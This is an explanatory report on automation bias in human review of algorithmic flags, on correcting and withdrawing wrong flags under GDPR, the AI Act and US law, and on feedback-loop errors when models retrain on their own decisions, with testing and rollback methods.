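*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's output. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, argues that it undermines human oversight, a safeguard that governments around the world have adopted. Of the 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents Green examined, 20 restricted decisions made without human involvement, 14 emphasised that staff could use their own discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" oversight without defining it precisely.

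Green cites evidence of both excessive trust and poor overrides. Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrode algorithms that recommended releasing a defendant, and were more likely to be harsh with Black defendants than with white defendants who had the same score. In one evaluation Green cites, however, child-welfare staff in Pennsylvania overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

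Green also argues that human oversight can make matters worse, because it gives agencies a reason to adopt a poor system and lets them blame junior staff when it fails. Green proposes instead that an agency justify using the system at all, show evidence that its form of oversight works, and get public approval before starting.

People can defer strongly to an AI's suggestions even when they are wrong. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately wrong AI suggestion. Wrong suggestions cut the share of cases that inexperienced readers rated correctly from 79.7% to 19.8%. For very experienced readers, the share fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

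The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the advice but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Wrong advice reduced accuracy whichever label it had. A second reviewer may therefore defer to a colleague's verdict much as they would to a machine's, which is a reason to hide the first verdict from them.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work. Many review screens create the same problem by requiring one click to uphold a flag but a written explanation to dismiss it. Requiring a short reason for either choice would remove the incentive to uphold flags, though it would slow down the easy cases.

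It is reasonable to object that much of this research tested people who had no stake in the task. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, and five of the nine used paid online participants. The evidence for the bias was much weaker when experts did work that resembled their real jobs, as they did in all four studies that did not find it. The radiologists show that experts can still have the bias, but results vary enough that an operator should measure it in its own reviewers instead of assuming they do or don't have it.

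### Keeping the reviewer's judgment separate

One way to reduce deference is to have reviewers record a judgment before they see the system's score. They can change their answer after seeing the score, but the operator keeps both answers and can send disagreements to someone else.

People can still be misled by AI advice when they make their own judgment first. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue samples, then estimated it again with AI advice. In 67 of 560 assessments, they followed the advice and moved their estimate across a 25% cut-off. Twenty-nine of these changes corrected a mistake, but 38 (about 7% of all assessments) replaced a correct judgment with a wrong one. Time pressure did not make such changes more common, though it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

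*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the United States Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. Participants switched from their own answer to wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases in one group and 3.9% in the other. These rates look far better than the radiologists' results, but the studies used different tasks and counted errors differently. Whether people made their own judgment before or after seeing the advice may therefore explain only part of the gap.

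A reviewer also knows that the system flagged every case in the queue, which suggests that something is wrong with each one. Mixing in unflagged cases weakens that suggestion. Including one unflagged case for every two flagged ones would add 547 cases and about 137 hours of review to the example above, so an operator might do this only for the most serious decisions.

A separate judgment adds little if it uses the same evidence as the first. Before upholding a flag, the reviewer should have to name at least one supporting fact that would exist even if the system had never produced the flag. This might be the cardholder's answer by phone for a payment, or proof of where the person was for a face match. A warning from a partner that has read the flag does not count, and neither does the reviewer's own impression that two faces look alike.

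An operator can measure deference by planting cases whose answers it knows, such as old flags since settled through a bank or by telephone. If 50 of the planted flags are false, the careful reviewer should dismiss about 45 of them and the deferring one about 10. Reviewing those 50 takes 12.5 hours. The set also needs some correct flags, because otherwise a reviewer who dismissed everything would get a perfect score. The planted cases have to look ordinary, and staff must remove them before anyone acts on the results.

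The share of flags that a reviewer upholds is an easier but rougher way to tell how carefully they are checking. In the example, the careful reviewer upholds 18% of flags and the one who defers upholds 82%. To interpret those numbers, the operator needs a rough idea of how many flags are correct.

### Limiting what a flag can do

Even good reviewers will let some false flags through, so it helps to limit the harm each one can cause. The simplest rule is that nobody should lose money, access or liberty because of a match alone. Suppose the organisation also requires independent evidence, which supports 90% of correct flags and 5% of false ones. About 86 correct flags and 50 false ones would remain. This requirement would delay everyone and miss nine or ten more true cases.

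The response to a flag can also match the strength of the evidence. Suppose each true case is a fraud worth $1,000, and blocking an honest customer costs $200 in lost business and complaints. Blocking all 1,094 flagged people would save $95,000 but cost nearly $200,000. If a $5 identity check stopped 80% of the frauds, it would save $76,000 and cost about $5,500. Some honest people can't easily produce identity documents, so they need another way to pass. The operator should also avoid recording the check as a sign of risk, because a later model might learn to treat it as one.

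When another organisation needs to know about a flag, the operator can pass on the evidence instead of the verdict. A useful message would give the date, what the software compared, the score and threshold, whether anyone reviewed the result, and how often similar flags turn out to be right. That last figure is probably the most useful single number. However, this approach shares more personal information, and a score means little to a recipient who does not know the model.

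Expiry dates prevent old mistakes from accumulating. A system that adds 1,000 false flags a year will have 10,000 after ten years if none expires, but only about 2,000 active at any time if each expires after two years. Correct flags expire as well, which gives persistent fraudsters another chance. An operator can reduce this risk by having flags based on weak evidence expire quickly, perhaps after 30 days for a match that nobody has reviewed, and keeping well-established findings longer. Renewal should require new evidence, because running the same comparison again will produce the same match.

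Finally, the operator should notify the flagged person and give them a way to challenge the flag. Appeals take staff time, and the operator may have to delay notice during an investigation to avoid warning a real fraudster. The notice also has to reach the person. According to another Associated Press (2017) report, a lawsuit alleged that Michigan's software sent questions to online accounts where claimants never saw them, then made findings against those who had not replied.

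Appeals alone would not have corrected Michigan's errors. Only 4,955 fraud cases from the period went through the appeals process. Based on the percentages in its review, the state reversed about 44,000, or 70%, of the 62,784 cases that nobody appealed. An operator who treated the lack of an appeal as confirmation would have stored those 44,000 cases as true examples of fraud.

### Withdrawing a flag everywhere

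Deleting a wrong flag from one database does not correct the decisions it has already influenced. The operator needs a log of who received each flag, when they received it, and which decisions used it. Each flag also needs an identifier that stays attached when it is shared, so a recipient can find the right entry later.

Partners also need to log where they send each flag. If an operator sends a flag to three partners and each passes it to two others, nine outside organisations hold a copy, but the operator knows of only three. Agreements to share flags should therefore require every recipient to pass on any withdrawal and confirm that it has done so.

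| What the wrong flag produced | How to correct it |
|---|---|
| The flag itself | Withdraw it and record the reason |
| Copies held by others | Send a withdrawal notice and ask for confirmation |
| Refusals and closed accounts | Decide again without the flag |
| Risk scores | Recalculate them without the flag or the refusals it caused |
| Findings from extra monitoring | Keep those that are true, with the number of checks it took to find them |
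| Training examples | Mark the label and every field that the flag affected |

Staff who reopen a decision before partners have withdrawn their copies of the flag may find one in a partner's file and mistake it for fresh confirmation.

A deleted match can also come back, because the two photographs still resemble each other and the software will match them again at the next check. To prevent this, the operator has to record that a reviewer ruled out that particular match, and the software has to check the record before it creates a flag. The record contains information about an innocent person, so only the matching software and a few staff should have access to it.

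One successful challenge should also prompt a search for other flags with the same cause. A lookalike may have caused only that one flag, but if the cause was a rule such as wage averaging, every finding made under that rule should be reviewed, whether or not the person complained. Reopening Michigan's 62,784 cases for 15 minutes each would take almost 15,700 hours, or about eight years of work for one person. The state finished its review two years after the program stopped making findings alone, and was then refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate $20 million settlement took nearly nine years, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024).

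When an operator withdraws a "fraud" label from a training example, they should replace it with "honest" only if someone has established that the person was honest. Otherwise they should leave the label blank, because the withdrawal alone does not prove honesty. The operator should also list every model version that trained on the wrong example, because correcting the data does not change a model that has already learned from it.

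### Legal duties in December 2026

The law already requires some of these steps. The table covers the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which is the European Union's main privacy law, the EU's AI Act, and the American Fair Credit Reporting Act.

| Rule | Main duty | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 16 | Correct inaccurate personal data without undue delay when the person asks | In force |
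| GDPR, Article 19 | Tell each recipient about a correction or erasure | In force |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Restricts significant decisions that a machine makes alone | In force; amendments to the GDPR under negotiation |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively | Applies from 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 |
| Fair Credit Reporting Act | Investigate disputed items in credit files | In force |

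Article 19 comes closest to the withdrawal procedure above. It requires an organisation to contact each recipient, unless that would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, and to tell the person who the recipients are if asked. An organisation without a log will struggle to do either.

With several exceptions, Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects. Green warns that an organisation may try to avoid the rule by adding a person who approves whatever the system recommends. Under British guidance that Green cites, Article 22 still applies if a human has merely "rubber-stamped" the decision.

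The European Commission has proposed changes to the GDPR, including Article 22. In March, *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), by the European digital rights network EDRi, reported that a draft from the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change to that article. The Council announced an agreed position on 21 October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White explains in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that this position was the starting point for negotiations, so the existing text still applies.

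In the United States, a credit agency must investigate a dispute for free, normally within 30 days. It can take up to 15 more days if the consumer sends further relevant information during that time. It must correct or delete an item that proves inaccurate or incomplete, or that it can't verify. After a deletion, the consumer can ask the agency to notify anyone they name who received the item in a report within the past six months, or within two years if the report was for employment. The European duty to inform recipients is stronger because it applies without a request and isn't limited to recent reports.

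Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to supply high-risk systems in a way that enables reviewers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias (the tendency to defer to a system's output) and override the output. An organisation that uses remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face, may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. Police, migration, border and asylum authorities are exempt from this requirement where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate.

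The rule does not guarantee two independent judgments. The Act's explanatory text, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two reviewers to be the person operating the system. In the opening example, two careful reviewers left ten false flags. Two reviewers who each caught only 20% of the false flags would leave about 640, even if their mistakes were independent.

None of Article 14 applies yet. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026), a regulation dated 8 July 2026, postponed it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices. Systems already in use before the relevant date generally fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but those intended for public authorities must comply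 by 2 August 2030 regardless.

Official technical standards are late as well. The October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) lists one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The rest are still in development. For now, a company that wants to show its reviewers are effective has to produce its own evidence.

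## Testing a retrained model before release and undoing a bad one

After correcting wrong labels, the operator still has to decide whether the next model version is good enough to use. Operators usually test a new version by holding some records back from training and counting how often the model's outputs match the labels on those records. In a retraining loop, this test can show improvement while the model gets worse, because the held-back records contain the same errors as the rest.

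The table continues the pessimistic calculation from earlier. Each round has 1,000 cases, of which 100 are truly positive, and every false positive enters the records as a positive label. As the model marks more cases positive, it also catches more of the 100, so suppose it misses 20, 15 and then 12 of them in successive rounds.

| Round | Wrong positives | Missed positives | Accuracy against recorded labels | Accuracy against ground truth |
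|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 20 | 98.0% | 89.0% |
| 2 | 171 | 15 | 98.5% | 81.4% |
| 3 | 244 | 12 | 98.8% | 74.4% |

Whenever the model wrongly predicts a positive, the records copy its decision, so testing against them counts the error as correct. Only the positives it missed count as mistakes. Measured accuracy therefore rises slightly while true accuracy falls by almost 15 points.

A different score, such as the popular *AUC*, may not help, even on clean test cases. The AUC is the probability that the model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, with ties counting as half. In their 2020 hospital simulation, Adam and colleagues found that a logistic regression's AUC stayed stable over 50 updates while its false positive rate kept rising. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which the updates barely changed even as they pushed more negative cases above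 the threshold. An operator therefore needs to measure the false positive rate at the threshold in use.

### Silent trials

Hospitals often test a model in a *silent trial*, in which it scores real patients but clinicians do not see the scores. Adam and colleagues point out in their 2022 paper that such a trial cannot capture error amplification. The feedback loop begins only when people act on the predictions. In a silent trial, if the model wrongly marks a patient as terminally ill, nobody changes the treatment, the patient recovers, and the record shows that the model was wrong.

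A silent trial is still worth running before a model's first release because it measures the false positive rate on labels that the model has not affected. The operator will later need that rate to estimate how many false labels have entered the records.

Testing against recent records is less reliable for a retrained model, because the previous version is usually still making the decisions that produce those records. Suppose the old version of a shop's fraud model wrongly blocks 90 honest payments and the shop records them all as fraud. A better version would block only 45 of them, but the test would count the other 45 as missed frauds and score it below the old version on these payments.

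### When a correct warning changes the outcome

Correct predictions can also spoil a model's future training data when people act on them, as staff did with the readmission warning in the earlier example. Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York, the University of Michigan and other institutions simulated this with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. The results first appeared in a 2022 preprint by Vaid, Sawant and colleagues, *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*.

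Adam and colleagues excluded this case from their definition of error amplification because it needs different remedies. Vaid and colleagues criticise earlier work on feedback loops for assuming unrealistic levels of neglect and of obedience to the model.

They simulated three situations. In the two that involved training a model on altered records, they set the threshold to catch 90% of deaths and measured *specificity*, the share of survivors the model correctly leaves unmarked.

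| Situation | How much the first model changed care | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A model that predicts death retrains once after use | 5% of its correct warnings prevented a death | Specificity fell from 0.44 to 0.27 |
| Developers build a model that predicts death after a kidney-injury model has been in use | 5% of the kidney model's correct warnings prevented an injury | Specificity was 0.58 instead of 0.63 |
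| The same, with a more effective kidney model | 50% of its correct warnings prevented an injury | Specificity was 0.54 instead of 0.63 |
| Both models run at once | Staff acted on 75% of correct warnings | Effective accuracy fell from 0.45 to 0.33 for kidney injury and from 0.49 to 0.35 for death |

Effective accuracy counts a prediction as useful only if it is correct and still valid. When staff act on one model's warning, the patient's condition changes, and the other model's prediction may no longer apply.

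The journal version, *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023), gives the losses as 9% to 39%, 8% to 15%, and 1% to 28% of the starting values. The fall from 0.44 to 0.27, for example, is 17 percentage points, or 39% of 0.44.

The size of the retraining result partly reflects an assumption that staff neglect patients rated low-risk. To represent this, the simulation changed the outcome to death for 1% of the patients whom the model had correctly rated low-risk. Among 1,000 patients of whom 100 would die, that adds about four deaths, while the 5% success rate prevents four or five. The added deaths have low scores, so catching 90% of deaths requires a lower threshold, which produces more false alarms. Vaid and colleagues say that retraining impairs the model even with little or no neglect.

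The decline levelled off after the first few retrainings. The simulation also covered only yes-or-no predictions from tables of patient data. Real hospitals rarely know in advance how often staff will follow a model or how well doing so will work. In the University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?*, co-author Girish Nadkarni says that models need regular maintenance and that people should not see them as unreliable.

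### Accurate predictions that harm patients

Even a real improvement in the AUC can accompany harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a hospital that wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because of the side effects. The hospital uses a model to predict six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who are likely to live longest. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who would benefit.

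Suppose there are 100 patients in the slow-growing group and 100 in the fast-growing group. When the hospital treated everyone, 60 of the slow-growing group and 50 of the fast-growing group survived for six months. Under the new policy, 60 and 30 survive. Twenty more patients die, but the AUC rises from 0.55 to 0.65 because the gap in survival between the model's two groups is now larger.

A model's AUC can fall because the model is helping patients. If a hospital starts treating people whom the model rates as likely to have a heart attack, and the treatment works, fewer of them have heart attacks. Their outcomes become more like everyone else's, so the AUC falls. Withdrawing the model because of its lower AUC would then harm patients.

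Van Amsterdam and colleagues also examine *calibration*, which means that events predicted with a 30% probability happen 30% of the time. They prove that if a model is well calibrated both before and after release, either patients received the same treatment as before or the change in treatment made no difference to their outcomes.

These proofs cover a deliberately simple setting, with two patient groups and a hospital that previously treated everyone or no one. They establish that a model can be accurate and still harm patients, but not how often this happens. The hospital has to compare patient outcomes as well as predictions to find out whether a model helps.

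### Freezing a reference set

Testing a new version starts with a *reference set* of cases that developers never use for training and whose answers were established independently of the system's decisions. The shop could build one by phoning a random sample of customers, both blocked and unblocked. It could add some of the payments it let through at random, once the bank has established what happened to them.

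Freezing the set means nobody edits or removes cases after seeing how a version performs on them. As fraud changes, the shop should add new batches, labeled with their dates, and report results for each batch separately. If a new version does worse on both old and new batches, retraining probably damaged it. If it does worse only on the new ones, fraudsters may have changed tactics.

A reference set can also become less reliable when developers use it repeatedly to choose between models. If they test 50 versions on it and keep the one that scores best, they have indirectly fitted the model to those cases. They should use other data for everyday choices and run only the final candidates on the reference set.

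A hospital may be unable to tell afterward whether a prediction was right, because treatment has already changed the outcome. Adam and colleagues suggest recording clinicians' opinions just before and just after they see a prediction, for a random fraction of patients. Comparing these opinions with the prediction measures how well the model agrees with clinicians' independent judgment and how much it influences that judgment. Developers can then exclude cases with unreliable predictions from the next update.

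For written records, *Clinical Model Autophagy* (Shih, 2026) proposes separate "Human Vaults" of documents that doctors wrote and verified without generative AI. It is an opinion article with no data. Shih acknowledges that older human records also have biases, and that busy doctors might mark documents as verified without really checking them.

### Simulating updates and planting errors

The developer next simulates several rounds of retraining, using older cases with reliable labels. Adam and colleagues recommend splitting the validation data, which developers hold back to check a model, into one part for ordinary checks and another for simulated updates. The simulated updates use batches about the size that the live system would collect.

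In each round of the simulation, the current version scores a batch, and its false positives become positive labels with probability *p*. The developer retrains on the resulting data and tests the new version on separate clean cases. The developer should run the simulation once with the best available estimate of *p* and once with *p* set to 1 as a worst case, and can also use it to compare thresholds and update schedules. A hospital should also simulate correct warnings that prevent the predicted outcome.

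*AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (ACP Internist, 2023) reports that the Mount Sinai and Michigan researchers advise simulating each model's updating strategy at every site where it will run, so one simulation may not be enough for a model used at several hospitals.

Planting known errors gives a more direct measure of how far mistakes spread. Suppose one round of training data contains 40,000 honest payments. The developer copies the data, relabels 1,000 of those payments as "fraud" in the copy, and trains one model on each version. Both models score 4,000 honest payments from the reference set. If the model trained with the planted errors wrongly blocks 60 more payments than the other, that is an extra 1.5%, or 600 in a full round of 40,000.

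If the shop stores every block as fraud, each planted error has led to 0.6 new ones, which is the carry-over in the one-number loop described earlier. With this carry-over and a constant number of fresh errors per round, errors would eventually build up to 2.5 times the number added each round. The carry-over may differ in later rounds, so this test supplements the full simulation.

A model's own mistakes cluster among similar cases, so the developer should plant errors by relabeling a group of similar payments, such as large first orders from new accounts, rather than payments chosen at random. It also helps to train the original version twice to see how many decisions change because of random variation in training alone. The developer should do all of this in a separate copy of the data and delete that copy afterwards.

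### How many checked cases a comparison needs

The next step is to compare the old and new versions on cases with known answers. Small differences in error rates take a surprisingly large number of cases to detect. If the old version has a false positive rate of 2% and the new one 3%, the number of true negatives needed for each version is:

7.85 × (0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97) / (0.03 − 0.02)² ≈ 3,800

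The two products in the brackets measure the random variation in each version's result, and the denominator is the square of the difference. The factor 7.85 comes from the conventional choices of a 5% risk of seeing a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real one. Detecting a difference half as large would take roughly four times as many cases.

Testing the two versions on separate samples takes about 7,600 independently checked negatives in total. At 15 minutes each, the operator would need 1,900 hours to check them. Running both versions on the same cases at least halves this time, and reduces it further if the versions make many of the same mistakes.

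| Overlap between the versions' false positives | Negatives on which they disagree | Checked negatives needed in total |
|---|---|---|
| Only by chance | 4.9% | 3,800 |
| The new version repeats half of the old version's | 3% | 2,350 |
| The new version repeats all of the old version's | 1% | 780 |

A retrained version usually resembles its predecessor, so one of the smaller numbers probably applies. The operator cannot know how much the two versions overlap until both have run, so they should plan for more cases than the minimum.

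To compare the versions, staff could check only the cases on which the two disagree, about 70 negatives in the middle row. But this would miss every mistake that both versions make, including those the new version learned from the old one, so the operator still needs a fully checked sample to estimate each version's actual false positive rate.

An overall rate can also hide a serious change for a small group. If a group makes up 5% of honest customers and accounts for the entire increase, its false positive rate rises from 2% to 22%. A sample of 3,800 would include about 190 of its members, and the number wrongly blocked would rise from about four to 42. The operator would easily see this by calculating the group's rate separately.

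### Releasing to a small share of cases

A version that passes these tests can start with a small random share of live cases while the old version handles the rest. The shop should keep each customer on one version so that the other version's blocks do not affect the comparison. It can then compare complaints, confirmed fraud and lost sales, as well as the models' predictions.

For medical models, van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend in a 2023 preprint a *cluster-randomised trial*, which gives randomly chosen caregivers access to the model and compares their patients' outcomes with those of other caregivers' patients. The trial randomises caregivers rather than patients because a doctor who sees predictions for some patients may start treating others differently. Comparing outcomes before and after release gives weaker evidence because other policies may have changed at the same time.

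A small release mostly protects against large failures. If the shop sends 5% of its 1,000 weekly payments to the new version, that version gets about 49 honest payments a week. If its false positive rate jumped from 5% to 40%, the problem would be obvious within a week, because it would wrongly block about 20 of them instead of two or three. But collecting 3,800 honest payments would take about a year and a half.

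A short trial release also cannot show what happens when the next version trains on the new version's decisions. Even if retraining occurs during the trial, only 5% of the latest data will come from those decisions. The operator should therefore widen the release in stages and test again after the first retraining that includes a large share of data from the new version's decisions.

### Checking labels before they enter training

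Checking incoming data can keep many false labels out of the next version of the model. For every label, the shop should record who or what supplied it and when, which model version made the decision, the score and threshold, and whether a person acted on it. Software can then handle each label according to its origin.

| Where the label came from | What the shop does with it |
|---|---|
| The bank, after investigating a dispute | Uses it for training |
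| A telephone check of randomly selected customers | Sends some cases to the reference set and uses the others for training |
| An employee who saw the model's score first | Uses it for training, but has others independently check a sample |
| The model's own block, with no later check | Quarantines it until independent evidence arrives |

The third row matters because an employee who usually defers to the model can turn its verdict into an apparently human label.

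Quarantine slows retraining, and some cases may never get an independent answer. If the operator has to use some stored verdicts, it should cap their share. Under Taori and Hashimoto's result, capping model-written labels at 20% of each round's new data limits the total shift to 1.25 times the shift a single training run can cause. This offers little protection if that single shift is already large.

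The checkpoint can also test a whole batch. Adam and colleagues (2020) propose comparing the share of recorded positives that the model had marked positive before and after release. In the example at the start of this section, the model catches 80 of 100 true positives in its first round. If its 90 false positives are also recorded as positives, it appears to have caught 170 of 190, or 89%. An unexpected rise like this suggests that the model is influencing its own labels.

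With batches this small, the rise is barely larger than chance would explain, so several batches would give a clearer answer. In a hospital, correct warnings that prevent deaths would lower the figure and could hide the rise.

Records of who acted on a prediction are especially important in that setting because the labels are true, so an audit would find no errors in them. Vaid and colleagues tested two ways to use such records. One added a column showing whether staff had acted on a patient's prediction, but models relied on it too heavily. The other dropped patients whose predictions staff had acted on from the training data, which left fewer examples of severe illness. Neither method fully restored performance, and specificity did not recover in the retraining simulation.

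### Why restoring the old version is not enough

When a new version is bad, the quickest response is to restore the previous saved version. This is usually the right first step because it limits further harm while staff investigate. In the table at the start of this section, going back from the third version to the first would cut the number of wrong positives per 1,000 cases from 244 to 90.

The training table would still contain all 505 false labels from the three rounds, along with 300 true positives, so almost 63% of its recorded positives would be wrong. The model would learn the false labels again at the next scheduled retraining. The operator should therefore stop automatic retraining when restoring the old version.

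The restored version may also behave differently from before, because the values of some of its inputs have changed. For example, the shop's model uses the number of recent blocks on an account. If the bad version blocked many honest customers, the restored version will treat them as riskier until the shop corrects those counts.

A more thorough remedy is to retrain on a *clean snapshot*, a copy of the training data saved before the first false label entered it, which may have been months before anyone noticed a problem. The developer has to start from fresh parameters or from a model version saved before the first bad update, because a model retrained from the bad version would keep some of what that version learned.

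Going back to a snapshot discards correct recent data along with the errors. If the shop recorded where each label came from, it can add back the bank's findings and the results of telephone checks. Without those records, it has to choose between losing all the recent data and keeping the errors.

*Machine unlearning* is designed to remove the influence of particular training rows without retraining the whole model. Exact methods are designed to give the same result as training without those rows. One approach divides the data into parts, for example ten, trains a separate model on each, and combines their answers. Removing a row then requires retraining only one of the ten models. Approximate methods instead adjust the existing model's parameters, which can take less computation but may leave some of the removed rows' influence.

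Unlearning is better suited to deleting one person's data on request than to removing errors from a long-running retraining loop. If the training data is split into ten parts, with a model trained on each, and 505 false labels are scattered across all ten, the developer has to retrain every model anyway. Dividing the data by date would help, because the developer could keep the models trained on data from before the errors.

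The developer also has to know which rows to remove, and the data valuation methods that Adam and colleagues tested were poor at finding a model's own errors. Removing the first round's 90 false labels would not remove the 415 that later versions produced after training on them. To find the later errors, the developer needs to know which version produced each label and what data that version trained on.

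None of these methods reverses what happened outside the model, so the operator still has to reopen decisions and withdraw shared flags separately.

### Official requirements in December 2026

Article 15(4) of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems that continue to learn after going on the market. It requires developers to minimise the risk that biased outputs affect later inputs, and to take suitable measures against any feedback loop that remains. It does not prescribe a particular test or maximum error rate. It is less clear how the article applies to a model that a company retrains offline and releases as a new version.

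This duty does not apply yet. Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* reproduces the amended timetable, which postpones Article 15 and the human-oversight rules in Article 14 until December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets manufacturers plan updates to medical devices through a *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer submits the plan when it seeks authorisation for the device. It can then make the changes covered by the plan without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). Some other changes still require a new submission.

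A predetermined change control plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and their likely impact, according to Vecchione in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*. The FDA published the final guidance in August 2025 as *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. The law firm Knobbe Martens quotes the FDA's standard statement that guidance documents do not create legally enforceable responsibilities.

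In their preprint, van Amsterdam and colleagues criticised the FDA's earlier principles for these plans because the monitoring they described seemed to centre on predictive performance. The radiotherapy model would have passed such monitoring. The criticism predates the final guidance, but a manufacturer can still address it by specifying in its plan which patient outcomes it will compare and what result would stop a release.
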